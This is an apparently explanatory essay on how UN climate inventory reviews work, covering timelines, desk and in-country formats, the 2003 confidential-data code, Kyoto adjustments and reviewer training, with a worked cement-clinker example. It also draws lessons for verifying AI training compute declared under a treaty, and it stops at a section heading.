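# Reviewers and confidential data in UN climate inventory reviews, and their lessons for checking AI training compute

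## How a national greenhouse gas inventory is reviewed

A national greenhouse gas inventory is a country's account, by source and year, of the greenhouse gases that human activity on its territory adds to or removes from the atmosphere. Countries must report their inventories to one another under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on which the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement build. Most figures in an inventory are calculated rather than measured, so other governments have reason to ask how a country arrived at them. Since 2003, experts nominated by governments have reviewed other countries' inventories under written rules.

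The Parties to the Convention (the states that have joined it and the European Union) adopted the first guidelines for inventory reviews in 1999 and revised them in 2002 (UNFCCC, 2013). Those guidelines covered only Annex I Parties, the industrialised countries listed in the treaty's first annex. The Paris Agreement extended expert review to every Party.

### What an inventory contains

The methods for compiling an inventory come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In a primer on its guidelines, IPCC (2008) divides emissions and removals into four sectors: energy; industrial processes and product use; agriculture, forestry and other land use; and waste. Each sector is divided into categories, such as transport, and sub-categories, such as cars. Countries calculate emissions and removals at the lowest level and add them up.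 They cover carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and a list of fluorinated gases, and repeat the calculations for every year in a series, so that a trend reflects changes in emissions rather than changes in method. Carbon dioxide from a car is counted in the country where the fuel was sold, while emissions from fuel for international shipping and aviation are excluded from national totals.

Most entries rest on one multiplication:

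Emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data measure the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of fuel burned. The emission factor is the quantity of gas emitted per unit of that activity.

Cement gives a compact example. Kilns heat limestone to make clinker, the intermediate product that mills grind into cement, and the limestone gives off carbon dioxide as it turns to lime. According to IPCC's *Cement Production*, the emission factor for clinker is its lime fraction multiplied by 0.785, the ratio of the molecular weight of carbon dioxide (44.01) to that of lime (56.08). Suppose a country produces 1,000,000 tonnes of clinker in a year and the clinker is 65 per cent lime:

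Emission factor = 0.65 × 0.785 = 0.51 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of clinker

Emissions = 1,000,000 × 0.51 = 510,000 tonnes of CO2

A full estimate adds a term for the dust that kilns produce. Either input can be wrong, because the production figure depends on what firms told the government and the lime content varies between countries and plants. The production figure may also be secret, because if the country has only one clinker producer, the activity data are that firm's output. A Party can enter "C", for confidential, in its tables instead of a number, and a separate code of practice governs what reviewers may then see.

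### From submission to published report

In 2014, the Parties set out the steps for reviewing Annex I inventories in the UNFCCC's *Guidelines for the technical review of information reported under the Convention*. Suppose the cement-making country reports 450,000 tonnes of CO2 from clinker, but the calculation above gives 510,000. The country submits its inventory by the 15 April deadline as a set of tables in a common format and a written report that explains the methods.

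The secretariat, the UN climate office in Bonn, checks the submission first. Within three weeks it should draft a status report on whether both parts have arrived, whether the tables cover all the required years and gases, and whether the Party has explained every gap. The Party has three weeks to comment. The secretariat also compares the figures with those of earlier years, of other Annex I Parties and, where available, of authoritative outside sources. The clinker entry would probably stand out at this point. Dividing 450,000 by 1,000,000 gives an implied emission factor of 0.45, which would mean clinker with only 57 per cent lime. The secretariat does not settle the matter itself, but sends its assessment to the Party at least seven weeks before the review and forwards it, with the Party's comments, to the review team.

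The review team judges the inventory. The secretariat selects its members from a roster of experts who have been nominated by governments and some international organisations and have passed a competence assessment. They serve in a personal capacity and may not review their own country, or a country that nominated or pays them. Two lead reviewers direct the team, one from an Annex I Party and one from outside that group. The UNFCCC defines their job as monitoring progress, coordinating the questions to the Party and the use of its answers, and seeing that the team applies the guidelines as other teams do. The whole team is responsible for the findings, and the lead reviewers have no casting vote.

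The secretariat should send the team its material a month before the review starts, and the team sends its first questions to the Party two weeks before. During the review week, the experts concentrate on the categories that contribute most to the national total or its trend, on problems from earlier reviews, and on figures the Party has recalculated. For the clinker entry, they would ask where the figure for lime content came from. The Party might produce plant analyses that support 57 per cent, which would settle the question, or it might find that it had used the wrong figure. If it fails to answer, or withholds data the team needs, the team must assume that the Party did not follow the reporting guidelines and must note this in its report.

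Reviewers face a similar restriction. They may compare a Party's activity data with outside sources, but if they cannot share the outside data with the Party, the review report should not contain recommendations based on the comparison.

On the last day the team gives the Party a list of provisional main findings, and the Party may send clarifications within two weeks. The remaining timetable adds up to 20 weeks:

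- The team drafts its report within six weeks of the review week.
- The secretariat takes up to four weeks to edit the draft and check that the team has treated this Party as other teams treat theirs.
- The Party has four weeks to comment.
- The team has four weeks to produce the final version.
- The secretariat publishes the report within two more.

Everyone involved should try to agree on the text of the report before publication. If they cannot agree, the Party may add its own explanation in a separate section, but it cannot remove the finding. If a Party leaves a serious problem of accuracy or completeness unaddressed through three successive reviews, the review team adds a prominent paragraph stating how many times it has notified the Party. The report must not contain political judgements.

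Reviews under the Paris Agreement follow the same order at a slower pace. They cover each Party's biennial transparency report, which includes the inventory. Under the rules adopted at the 2018 UNFCCC conference, the secretariat agrees the date of the review week with the Party at least 14 weeks ahead and puts the team together at least ten weeks ahead. The team should send its preliminary questions four weeks ahead. After the review week, the team has two months to draft its report, the Party has one month to comment, and the team has another month to finish. Developing countries that need more time may take three months to comment. The whole process should take no more than 12 months.

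### Desk, centralized and in-country reviews

Experts can do this work from home, in a joint meeting or in the country under review. Both sets of rules allow all three formats but limit their use differently.

| Format | Where the experts work | Annex I inventories, 2014 guidelines | Biennial transparency reports, 2018 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | Each in their own country | At most once every three years for each Party; experienced experts only; up to two inventories per review | No more than once every five years; unsuitable for the first report after a new or updated national climate plan, or for a report on whether the Party achieved its plan |
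| Centralized | Together in one place | Up to four inventories per review | The usual alternative to a desk review; one team may take several Parties |
| In-country | In the country under review | At least once every five years for each Party | For the first report, and for at least two reports in ten years; developing countries that need flexibility may choose a centralized review instead |

The format affects what a team can find out. In a desk review, the experts give priority to unresolved problems from earlier years and to recalculations that changed a category by more than 2 per cent or the national total by more than 0.5 per cent. In a centralized review, they work through the full list of checks. Only a visiting team also has the task of following what the guidelines call the "paper trail" from data collection to the published estimate, and of examining how the country keeps its records.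 For the clinker entry, the team might look at the cement plants' returns instead of reading a description of them.

A visit also makes questions easier to settle. In *The Technical Expert Review (TER)* (2026), Transparency Partnership's training slides for officials, a participant in reviews under the Paris Agreement describes written replies as time-consuming and suggests that officials resolve open points with the reviewers in person. Germany's first review team under the agreement visited Dessau, where the country's environment agency is based, from 8 to 12 September 2025, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the technical expert review of the first biennial transparency report*.

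The secretariat schedules these visits with the Party's consent and in close coordination with it, even when the rules make a visit due, so they are not inspections in the arms-control sense. A team that suspects a problem can recommend that the next review take place in the country, giving its reasons and a list of questions, but it cannot arrive unannounced.

### What hangs on the result

Under the Convention alone, a poor review led to a critical published report and the same questions the following year. Inventory errors mattered more under the Kyoto Protocol, because it gave industrialised countries binding emission limits and allowed them to trade emission allowances. Leaving emissions out of the inventory could help a country meet its limit or give it more allowances to sell.

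If a Party failed to correct a faulty estimate, Kyoto reviewers could calculate an adjustment, a replacement figure set cautiously so that the country gained nothing from the fault. In the clinker example, the team might have replaced the 450,000 tonnes with 510,000 or more. Reviewers could also report an unresolved problem as a "question of implementation", which opened a case before the Protocol's Compliance Committee. The committee's enforcement branch could suspend a country's right to trade.

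Reviewers under the Paris Agreement have no such power. The Parties agreed that the process would be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of national sovereignty. A team faced with the 450,000 tonnes can recommend a correction if the Party has departed from a mandatory provision, or offer an "encouragement" if the provision is optional. It is not allowed to judge whether the country's climate target is ambitious enough or its policies adequate.

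The Paris Agreement has a compliance committee of 12 elected members, but it has no power to impose penalties. The committee must take up the case of a Party that has not submitted a mandatory report, but in such cases it may not address the content of the Party's reports. It may act on "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a Party's information and the reporting rules only if that Party consents. A country that reports on time but calculates its emissions badly can therefore refuse any action by the committee.

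UNFCCC (2026) describes a final, public stage after reporting and expert review, called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Other governments send the Party written questions and then question it in a session that observers can attend and anyone can watch online. The review report is among the documents they consider.

Whether this is enough to improve the numbers is a matter of judgement. *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) credits the UN reviews with material improvements in what countries report. The four specialists who wrote it have long experience of inventories and their review. They helped to build the system, which is a reason for some caution, but they also criticise it at length. The reviews may work partly because many faults are not attempts to deceive. The Transparency Partnership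 slides mention numerous small inconsistencies, and recommendations that a country cannot carry out for lack of data or staff. A penalty would do little about those. It would matter more for a country that understated its emissions on purpose, and in that case the Paris procedure depends heavily on the country's concern for its reputation. The Parties will have a chance to change the rules in a first official review, due by 2028 according to C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026).

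### Why compare inventories with AI training

A treaty that limited large AI training runs would also need a way to check what states declared. It might require them to declare training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Like the clinker entry, this total can be calculated by multiplying, here the number of chips, their running time, their maximum speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they reached. To repeat the calculation, reviewers would need the number of chips, their running time and their utilisation, which training logs, the machine records of a training run, can show. But the logs can also show the run's settings and results, which a developer would have strong commercial reasons to keep from its competitors. A limit would also give states a motive to declare too little,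 as the Kyoto limits did, and the reviewers might come from rival states. Inventory reviews are a useful precedent because foreign experts have long used them to check governments' figures, including some based on data that the government will not publish.

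## Writing the rules for confidential data, 2000–2004

A national total normally hides what any one company produces, because many companies contribute to it. This protection fails in a small industry, as the case of the single clinker producer showed. With two producers, outsiders cannot work out what each one makes, but each owner can subtract its own output from the total to find the other's. If two plants together make 500 tonnes of a chemical in a year, the owner of the plant that made 320 tonnes can tell that its rival made 180.

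The UNFCCC secretariat's *Treatment of confidential information by international treaty bodies and organizations* (2002) sets out one remedy, which is to publish only figures that combine three or more data points. With three producers, each owner learns only the sum of the other two, though that may still reveal a lot if one of them is very small. A country with one or two plants cannot apply the rule unless it combines the industry's figures with those of other industries.

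Hiding the production figure also does not always keep production secret. In the clinker example, the country made 1,000,000 tonnes and reported emissions of 450,000 tonnes of CO2. A competitor who saw only the emissions could divide them by the ordinary factor of 0.51 and estimate output at about 880,000 tonnes. If the country also published the factor it had used, 0.45, the same division would give exactly 1,000,000. To keep its output secret, the country may have to combine its clinker emissions with those of other industries. The reporting guidelines of the time allowed some aggregation to protect "confidential business and military information", although countries were supposed to give the most detailed breakdown possible. But a reviewer cannot test an emission factor against a total that mixes cement with lime and glass.

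### How much data was secret

The secretariat counted the cases in UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003), a note it prepared for a meeting of governments that June. In 2000–2002, 13 Parties either claimed confidentiality for something in their inventories or aggregated data so that no single data point would show. The note lists the information that Parties designated as confidential by source:

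| Sector | Sub-sector | Sources | Number of Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Stationary combustion | Reference approach (a cross-check based on national fuel supply) | 1 |
| Energy | Stationary combustion | Fuels used as raw materials or for other purposes than energy | 1 |
| Energy | Fugitive emissions (leaks) | Coal and other solid fuels | 2 |
| Industrial processes | Mineral products | Cement, lime, limestone and dolomite use, asphalt roofing, road paving, glass | 2 |
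| Industrial processes | Chemical industry | Ammonia, nitric acid, adipic acid, carbide, carbon black, styrene | 6 |
| Industrial processes | Metal production | Iron and steel, aluminium, aluminium and magnesium foundries | 6 |
| Industrial processes | Production of halocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride | HCFC-22, a refrigerant | 1 |
| Industrial processes | Consumption of halocarbons and sulphur hexafluoride | Substitutes for ozone-depleting substances, semiconductor manufacture, total potential emissions | 5 |

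The last column adds up to 24, so some of the 13 Parties must appear in more than one row. Industrial processes account for 20 of the 24 entries. This fits the one-plant problem. A country may well have only one adipic acid plant or aluminium smelter, but it will have thousands of farms.

Reviewers can also need confidential data that does not appear in the published tables. The 2002 technical paper gives the example of a government that compiles its energy statistics from company questionnaires. The national total for fuel use is not confidential, but the individual replies may be, and a reviewer may need to see them to check the total.

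The secretariat expected the amount of confidential information to stay small, but thought Parties might provide more once procedures existed to protect it. Some countries had already shown confidential data to review teams during visits.

### How other treaties handled secrets

The Parties took up the question in 2001, when they agreed the Kyoto Protocol's review guidelines. They asked the secretariat to study how other international bodies handled confidential data and invited governments to send in their views. The study led to the 2002 technical paper.

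UNFCCC's paper sorts confidentiality arrangements by who classifies the information, who has access to it and how the holder passes it on. The Party may classify its own information, justifying the claim by domestic law, by criteria in the treaty or not at all. Alternatively, the treaty's secretariat may decide, case by case or by applying criteria to all data. Access may stop with the Party, extend to the treaty body's staff or to all Parties, or belong only to an outside body that adds up the figures. The holder may disclose the data under a guarantee of secrecy, release only aggregate or anonymous figures, or hand the data to a third party. The secretariat classified six agreements and organisations in this way:

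| Agreement or body | Who classifies | Who has access | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone-depleting substances) | The Party, without justification | An outside aggregator; all Parties | Aggregate or anonymous figures; third party |
| CITES (trade in endangered species) | The secretariat, by criteria | All Parties | Aggregate or anonymous figures |
| World Trade Organization, intellectual property agreement | The Party, by criteria or proof of harm; the authority, by criteria | The Party and the authority's staff | Third party; guarantee of secrecy |
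| North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) | The Party, under domestic law | The Party and the authority's staff | Guarantee of secrecy; third party |
| European Environment Agency | The Party, under domestic law | The Party and the authority's staff | Aggregate or anonymous figures |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The authority, by criteria | Not classified | Not classified |

The entry for the Chemical Weapons Convention is incomplete even on classification, because the paper's text describes a system in which either the Party or the head of the treaty's organisation can decide how information is classified.

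The Montreal Protocol was the most similar in subject matter, since its Parties also report industrial quantities every year. It treats national production of the controlled chemicals as confidential but not national consumption, which is production plus imports minus exports. Its secretariat publishes totals across all Parties. A Party may see another's confidential data if it guarantees in writing to keep them secret, but by 2002 no Party had asked. From 1976, under a separate industry arrangement, chemical companies reported their production and sales of fluorocarbons to independent accountants, who compiled the results so that no company's figures could be identified.

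Aggregation of this kind serves a body that needs a world total, but it is of little use to a review team, which has to test one country's figure. This made Article 12.9 of the Climate Convention an awkward starting point. Under the article, a Party may designate information as confidential, following criteria that the Conference of the Parties was to establish. The secretariat must then aggregate the information before passing it to any body involved in review. Applied strictly to the clinker producer, the article would prevent the review team from seeing the one number it needed.

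The technical paper also gave general advice, little of which the climate code followed. It said that exceptions to openness should be clearly defined, and that whoever applies them should weigh the harm of disclosure against the public's interest in the information. Any body that settles a dispute should weigh the two again.

### What governments asked for

Only two government submissions had arrived by August 2002, one jointly from New Zealand and Canada and one from the United States. The secretariat reproduced both in the UNFCCC's *Views on the treatment of confidential data during the review activities* (2002). VERTIC, a London organisation that studies treaty verification, sent a third submission, which the secretariat did not circulate because it came from a non-governmental body.

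Both submissions proposed limiting access to the smallest number of people who could review the source in question. Those people should have been trained and shown that they understood the training, and their duty of secrecy should continue after their service ended. Both submissions also proposed that the secretariat write the detailed procedures.

New Zealand and Canada gave more weight to governments outside the review, arguing that protection had to be balanced against other Parties' need to assess the data a team had relied on. They asked the secretariat to look for ways to publish as much as possible, for instance in aggregated form. They were willing to let experts see confidential data in desk reviews if the Parties could agree on safeguards. They did not want the talks to cover what kinds of information could count as confidential, which they considered outside the mandate.

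The United States reasoned that if Parties always used their right under Article 12.9 to have confidential information aggregated, review teams would never receive such information and would need no rules for handling it. It saw a need for rules because a Party might choose to show reviewers more than the Convention required, and a promise of protection would encourage it to do so. It also held that until the Parties set the criteria mentioned in the article, any confidentiality claim that came with a reason should count as valid. It ruled out access to confidential information in desk reviews because the secretariat could not supervise an expert working from home.

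The United States treated access as a concession by the Party under review, while New Zealand and Canada treated it as one side of a balance in which other governments also had a claim. The opening paragraph of the adopted code closely follows the American position. It restates the right in Article 12.9 and then applies the code to cases in which a Party "voluntarily" allows access to more.

In October 2002 the Convention's scientific advisory body, in which all Parties take part, put off the decision and asked the secretariat for a draft. The secretariat published one in May 2003, and governments revised it in Bonn the following month. Their text, in UNFCCC's *Issues relating to reporting and review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003), matches the final version almost word for word. The Conference of the Parties adopted the final version on 12 December 2003, according to the UN record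 of UNFCCC's *Issues relating to the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003).

### A clinker figure under the code

The UNFCCC's *Code of Practice for the Treatment of Confidential Information* has 16 paragraphs, and the secretariat added its own working procedures. Suppose the clinker country has a single producer and wants to keep the figure of 1,000,000 tonnes confidential.

First, the country's government office responsible for the inventory, or for climate matters generally, signs a notification that the figure is confidential and attaches the legal basis for protecting it, including the relevant laws and regulations. The code gives the secretariat no power to reject this claim. The secretariat confirms receipt and assures the country in writing that it will follow the code.

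The country then sends the figure on paper, clearly marked and separate from the rest of the inventory. Sending it separately reduces the risk that staff will publish the number by accident, and means they do not have to treat the whole inventory as secret. The secretariat had considered encrypted files but judged that they might not be the best use of its resources for so little data. UNFCCC has updated these procedures in its code for Paris Agreement reviews, which builds on the 2003 decision.

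Under the UNFCCC's working procedures, staff in Bonn keep the document in a locked filing cabinet that holds nothing else. A log records the date, the Party, a document number, and each time someone signs the document out or returns it. Staff do not enter the figure in the greenhouse gas database. This prevents a leak, but without the production figure, the secretariat's initial comparison of countries and years would probably not show the implied emission factor of 0.45, which was the first sign that something was wrong.

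Access depends on need. The staff member coordinating the country's review may see the document, as may the lead reviewers and the expert for the sector concerned. For the clinker figure, that would usually mean three reviewers. Before giving permission, the manager of the inventories programme checks that none of them has disclosed a conflict of interest over the data. An expert with a known conflict cannot join the team for that country. The check relies mainly on honesty, since a reviewer who had advised a rival cement company and not disclosed it could pass.

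What happens next depends on the format of the review:

- In a desk review, the experts do not receive the figure. The secretariat argued in its May 2003 note that little would be lost, because under the guidelines of the time desk reviews took place only in the two years after an in-country review.
- In a centralized review, the three experts may read the document while the responsible staff member supervises. They may not copy it or take it away. If the review takes place in another building, the staff member carries the document there in a sealed envelope and may not leave it unattended.
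- During a country visit, the host decides whether to show the data and applies its own procedures. The reviewers remain bound by their agreement with the secretariat.

Reviewers lose access to confidential data when the review week ends, so the procedures urge a visiting team to settle every question about the data before it leaves. An expert drafting the report three weeks later cannot go back to the documents to check, for example, whether a figure for a plant's lime content was a yearly average or a single sample.

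Any internal team document that contains the figure also becomes confidential, and the figure may not appear in the review report.

In the secretariat's 2002 scheme, this arrangement is closest to NAFTA's. The Party classifies the information, citing its own law, and a few authorised people see it under a guarantee of secrecy.

### What the governments changed

Some of the changes made to the secretariat's 12-paragraph draft in June 2003 tightened the rules. They added provisions on conflicts of interest and a requirement to make reviewers aware of their personal liability and the possible legal consequences of disclosure. They also added the sentence that bars confidential information from review reports. The draft had protected only documents that contained such information, although the secretariat's explanation of the draft made clear that a report must not reveal it.

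The draft required reviewers who needed to handle confidential information to be "trained and tested". The adopted text, however, dropped the testing and required only that they be instructed in their responsibilities and trained in procedures. The omission is surprising, because both government submissions had asked for reviewers to demonstrate their understanding.

Some testing remained. UNFCCC's *Issues relating to the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories*, an advance version of the decision that adopted the code, also set up an online course on handling confidential information for lead reviewers and anyone else who would see such data. The course's examination was a "self-check" taken without an instructor, and the secretariat was to add a short seminar. But new reviewers had to pass an examination for the basic course on reviewing inventories before they could join a team.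 The secretariat had to apply the code from 2004, but the confidentiality course would only run in 2005 and 2006.

The new wording on liability was also weaker than it sounds, because the code specifies no penalty. In December 2003 the Parties left the consequences of a breach for their advisory body to consider later. The technical paper had described stricter rules for the staff who administer the Chemical Weapons Convention, including dismissal, but the climate secretariat could not dismiss reviewers it did not employ. In its note, the secretariat had suggested reporting misconduct to the government that nominated the expert, which would work only if that government objected to the misconduct.

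Every reviewer had to sign a separate agreement, which gave some protection even to figures that the Party had not formally claimed as confidential. Reviewers promised to use information from the review only for the review, to say nothing about findings while it was under way, and not to disclose unpublished information without the consent of both the Party and the secretariat.

### The criteria promised in Article 12.9

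The Convention left the Conference of the Parties to decide what could count as confidential. In 2002 New Zealand and Canada thought the question fell outside the mandate for the talks. The secretariat said in its 2003 note that it was not proposing a definition or criteria, and the adopted code still referred to criteria "to be established". Two years later the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol applied the code unchanged, and the criteria seem never to have been written.

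The Party's own claim has therefore determined whether data are treated as confidential. The Party must cite a legal basis, but no one has the job of deciding whether that law covers the data or whether publication would harm anyone. The secretariat had also suggested that a Party state how long the protection should last. Neither version of the code included this, so a claim can remain in force for a plant that closed years ago.

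Omitting criteria had some merit. Someone would have had to apply them, and a Party that feared losing the argument could have aggregated its data or withheld them. Under a voluntary system, reviewers may receive more data if the rule on claims is generous than if it is strict. The low count for 2000–2002 also doesn't suggest widespread abuse, although the result of a review had few consequences in those years. Once inventories determined whether a country had met a binding limit, it could gain financially from a claim of confidentiality.

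### Withholding data under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto rules addressed that danger by placing a burden on Parties that wanted secrecy. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties serving as the meeting* (2006) contains the decisions the Protocol's Parties took at their first session, in late 2005. Under the review guidelines, a team could ask for the data behind an estimate. A Party that considered the data confidential had to explain the basis for protecting them. Once assured of secrecy, it had to submit them in a way that let the team judge whether the estimate followed the IPCC's methods. This was an obligation, whereas the Convention code provided for voluntary access. But the Party was to submit the data "in accordance with domestic law", which left a gap because a domestic law might forbid showing them to foreigners.

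A Party that did not provide the data risked an adjustment, the cautious replacement figure described earlier. Insufficient transparency was enough to start the procedure, so the team did not have to prove that the estimate was wrong or know whether it was too high or too low.

The procedure gave the Party time to reconsider. Within 25 weeks of the inventory deadline, the team had to send it a list of problems and mark those that would need an adjustment. The Party then had six weeks to comment or, if the team asked, to provide a revised estimate. If the problem remained, the team had eight weeks to calculate a replacement estimate and draft its report, and the Party had four weeks to accept or reject the replacement. A disagreement went to the Compliance Committee.

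To calculate the replacement, the team made a basic estimate and multiplied it by a conservativeness factor:

Adjusted estimate = M × CF

M was normally the result of the IPCC's simplest method, using national data where the team could rely on them and international data otherwise. CF came from a table and moved the result against the Party's interest. For the years in which the emission limit applied, the adjusted figure could not be lower than the Party's submitted figure. For the base year the rule was reversed, because higher emissions in that year gave the Party a larger allowance.

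Suppose the clinker country refuses to show its production data, and the team finds a figure of 1,000,000 tonnes in international statistics. With the ordinary emission factor and an illustrative conservativeness factor of 1.06:

M = 1,000,000 × 0.51 = 510,000 tonnes of CO2

Adjusted estimate = 510,000 × 1.06 = 540,600 tonnes of CO2

The country's account rises 90,600 tonnes above what it reported. If the country had disclosed its data and corrected the factor, the increase would have been 60,000 tonnes, which is 30,600 less.

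The country has an incentive to disclose its data only if the adjusted figure is higher than the true one. If the plant had emitted 600,000 tonnes, the country would do better to withhold the data and accept the adjusted figure of 540,600. A review team could depart from the standard factor if it believed the result was too low, but it had to justify this in its report, and without the confidential data it would have lacked much of the evidence.

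International statistics may not help either. The rules preferred international sources whose data originally came from the countries themselves, so a number that a government kept secret at home might well be missing there too. The team would then have to use weaker methods that are poor guides to what happens in a single factory, such as extending an earlier trend or scaling an average from comparable countries by population or economic output.

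Another 2005 decision dealt with delayed access to confidential data. If a review team did not get access to information that a Party had designated as confidential, the review report had to identify that information. A later team that did see the data could recommend adjustments for the earlier years as well, although adjustments usually applied to one year at a time. The wording seems to cover years in which a Party refused access and years in which the team had no access because it was conducting a desk review. The Parties also ruled out desk reviews for the inventory of the final year of the commitment period, so each country would face at least one late review in which its confidential data could be examined. Only the adjustment for the current year counted towards a Party's eligibility to trade.

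None of this applied under the Convention alone, where a team could only criticise a refusal in its report.

### What a reader of the report can check

Adjustments addressed Parties that refused to show reviewers their confidential data. When a Party did show its data, readers of the review report still had to trust findings without seeing the basis for them, which was the problem New Zealand and Canada had raised in 2002.

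The clinker case shows how little a report can disclose. Suppose the three reviewers read the production figure and conclude that the emission factor is too low and should be 0.51. If the report gave that factor and the country then published corrected emissions of 510,000 tonnes, anyone could divide the emissions by the factor to get the plant's output. To prevent this, either the reviewers would have to ask for a better estimate of lime content without mentioning a number, or the country would have to publish the corrected emissions only as part of a larger total. In the first case, readers would still see the reported emissions rise from 450,000 to 510,000 tonnes after the review.

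Readers learn even less when the reviewers are satisfied. If a report doesn't comment on clinker, they can't tell whether the reviewers checked the data carefully or not at all. The secretariat partly addressed this in its May 2003 note, which said that a team that considered confidential information should say so in its report, along with any relevant conclusions. Neither version of the code includes that instruction. The Kyoto Parties later required reports to name confidential data that a team had requested and not seen, but the code doesn't require reports to name the confidential data a team did see. The code also doesn't include methods for publishing as much as possible, which New Zealand and Canada had requested.

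Repeated reviews provide some protection, because one expert may notice a mistake that another missed. Under the Kyoto rules, neither the same lead reviewers nor an identical team could review a country's inventory two years in a row. The next team could still read any document kept in the secretariat's cabinet. But the host keeps data shown only during a visit, so a later team has to ask for them again and may get a different answer. It cannot be sure that it is seeing the file the earlier team saw unless that team's notes are detailed enough to compare.

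This weakness was tolerable for most inventories of the early 2000s, because few sources were confidential and anyone could recalculate the rest of the national total. The weakness grows with the share of the total that is confidential. If a country's compliance with its limit depended on one confidential source, outsiders would be relying on the word of about three people, and would want to know who had nominated them and how they had qualified.

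## How reviewers are nominated, examined and led, 2002–2014

Governments nominated inventory reviewers. An engineer who compiled the industrial part of a non-Annex I country's inventory might be well able to check another country's clinker figure, but to join a review team she needed her government's nomination, a place on a course, a pass in the examination, an invitation from the secretariat and someone to pay for the trip. Somebody could stop her at each step, sometimes for reasons unrelated to her competence.

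### Nomination

Governments nominate experts to the roster through their national focal points, the offices that approve each country's nominations. According to UNFCCC's *Overview of the existing training programmes for technical expert reviews* (2019), the secretariat usually asks the focal points for names once a year, then invites people on the roster to train. Each nomination covers particular tasks, so an expert nominated to analyse developing countries' reports but not Annex I inventories might not hear about the inventory course.

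According to UNFCCC's *Roster of Experts*, experts now start the process themselves by completing an online profile, which the focal point or a "roster custodian" approves or rejects. The government decides under either procedure. UNFCCC's 2005 Kyoto review guidelines and its 2014 guidelines list no grounds on which a focal point may refuse an expert, and they give the expert no appeal. An official could turn the engineer down because the ministry needed her for her regular work or because she had embarrassed the government, or could leave the request unanswered.

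Intergovernmental organisations can also nominate experts. Under both sets of guidelines, the secretariat may choose these nominees only in exceptional cases, when no government nominee has the expertise the task requires.

### The courses of 2003

Being on the roster did not qualify the engineer to review anything. The secretariat held pilot training seminars in 2002 and 2003. UNFCCC circulated a draft of a formal programme in June 2003, and the Parties adopted the programme, with four courses on inventory reviews, that December. UNFCCC's *Issues relating to the implementation of Article 8 of the Kyoto Protocol* (2003), a decision also from December, proposed three more courses on the Protocol's own rules, which the Protocol's Parties approved in 2005.

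| Course | Planned years | Who had to pass an examination |
|---|---|---|
| Basic course: review rules, energy, fugitive emissions, industrial processes, agriculture, waste | 2004–2006 | New reviewers, and anyone with fewer than two reviews before 2004 |
| Land use and forestry | 2005, then part of the basic course | Reviewers of that sector |
| Communication and consensus in teams | 2004–2006 | Nobody; self-check only |
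| Handling confidential information | 2005–2006 | Nobody; self-check only |
| National systems (a country's arrangements for compiling its inventory) | 2005–2006 | Reviewers of national systems; lead reviewers |
| Adjustments | 2005–2006 | Anyone who might apply an adjustment; lead reviewers |
| Accounting for emission allowances | 2005–2006 | Reviewers of those accounts; lead reviewers |

The engineer would begin with the basic course. She would study online, or from a CD-ROM if she had no easy internet access, and email questions to an instructor. If the secretariat could afford it, the course ended with a seminar, where candidates usually sat the examination.

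The taught course had few places. About 30 people took part in each round, and the secretariat tried to organise two rounds a year. It gave priority to national inventory experts from Parties that had taken no part in reviews before 2004, so the engineer's chances depended partly on whether her country had taken part before then. The programme relied on donations. The Parties made it "subject to the availability of resources" and encouraged the wealthier industrialised countries to contribute.

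Reviewers who had taken part in two reviews before 2004 did not have to take the basic examination. The Kyoto guidelines also let experts decline the training, but those who did had to pass a similar assessment.

### Revisions and falling pass rates

In 2010 the secretariat introduced an optional course on complex models. More Annex I Parties were estimating emissions with computer models instead of simply multiplying activity data by an emission factor, and reviewers needed to know how to scrutinize the models. The secretariat also began annual refresher seminars for experienced reviewers.

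The Parties adopted a new training programme in 2014 to match that year's review guidelines and the IPCC's 2006 methods. According to the UNFCCC, rewriting the courses took more than 70 weeks and involved six consultants and eleven of the secretariat's review officers. New reviewers took an overview course and one of five sector courses: energy, industrial processes and product use, agriculture, land use and forestry, or waste.

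The engineer would have had eight weeks to study online. At a three-day seminar afterwards, participants rehearsed a centralized review using inventories that Annex I Parties had submitted, drafting questions to the Party and writing review reports. She would then have taken a two-hour overview exam without notes and a three-hour exam on industrial processes, each with a pass mark of 65 out of 100. The new programme had no separate course on confidential information, and the course on teamwork was optional.

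Pass rates in the taught course have generally fallen since 2002, with a marked drop from 2016. The secretariat suggested several reasons:

- Early candidates included many authors of the IPCC's guidelines, as well as officials preparing their own inventories for the stricter Kyoto reviews.
- The courses of 2015 were on average twice as long as the old ones, and most participants had trouble finishing them on time.
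- National inventory staff had more reports to write than before.
- The secretariat kept giving priority to experts from non-Annex I countries, whose experience with inventories varied.

Candidates who studied without an instructor passed more often than those in the taught course. Most of them came from Annex I countries and already had some experience of inventories and reviews. The decline is weak evidence that the teaching got worse, because the candidates changed too. The secretariat concluded that candidates needed a solid knowledge of inventory methods before they started. This limits how far training can widen the pool of reviewers, because a country without a strong inventory team has few people likely to pass.

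### Failing the examination

Candidates who failed could try once more if they had completed the coursework on time and the resit cost the secretariat nothing extra. Secretariat staff had to supervise the examination in person, so the cost condition largely decided who got a second chance. Experts from Annex I countries could resit when secretariat staff came to review their country's inventory, or when they themselves travelled to Bonn. Non-Annex I countries had no such reviews. UNFCCC reported in 2019 that few of their experts had managed to resit, and that most had given up trying to become reviewers after failing once.

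An online examination would have solved the travel problem. From 2015 the secretariat ran one for experts who analysed developing countries' biennial update reports, a forerunner of today's biennial transparency reports. Candidates could resit as often as they liked, and pass rates were 4 to 20 per cent higher once the resits counted. The average mark for the inventory modules was 64.1, just under the pass mark. But the secretariat had too few staff to write many versions of each paper, so it worried that candidates at home would photograph the questions. According to UNFCCC's *Training programmes for expert reviewers*, experts training for Paris Agreement reviews may now resit twice in a calendar year, but still only if this costs the secretariat nothing extra.

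### From the roster to a team

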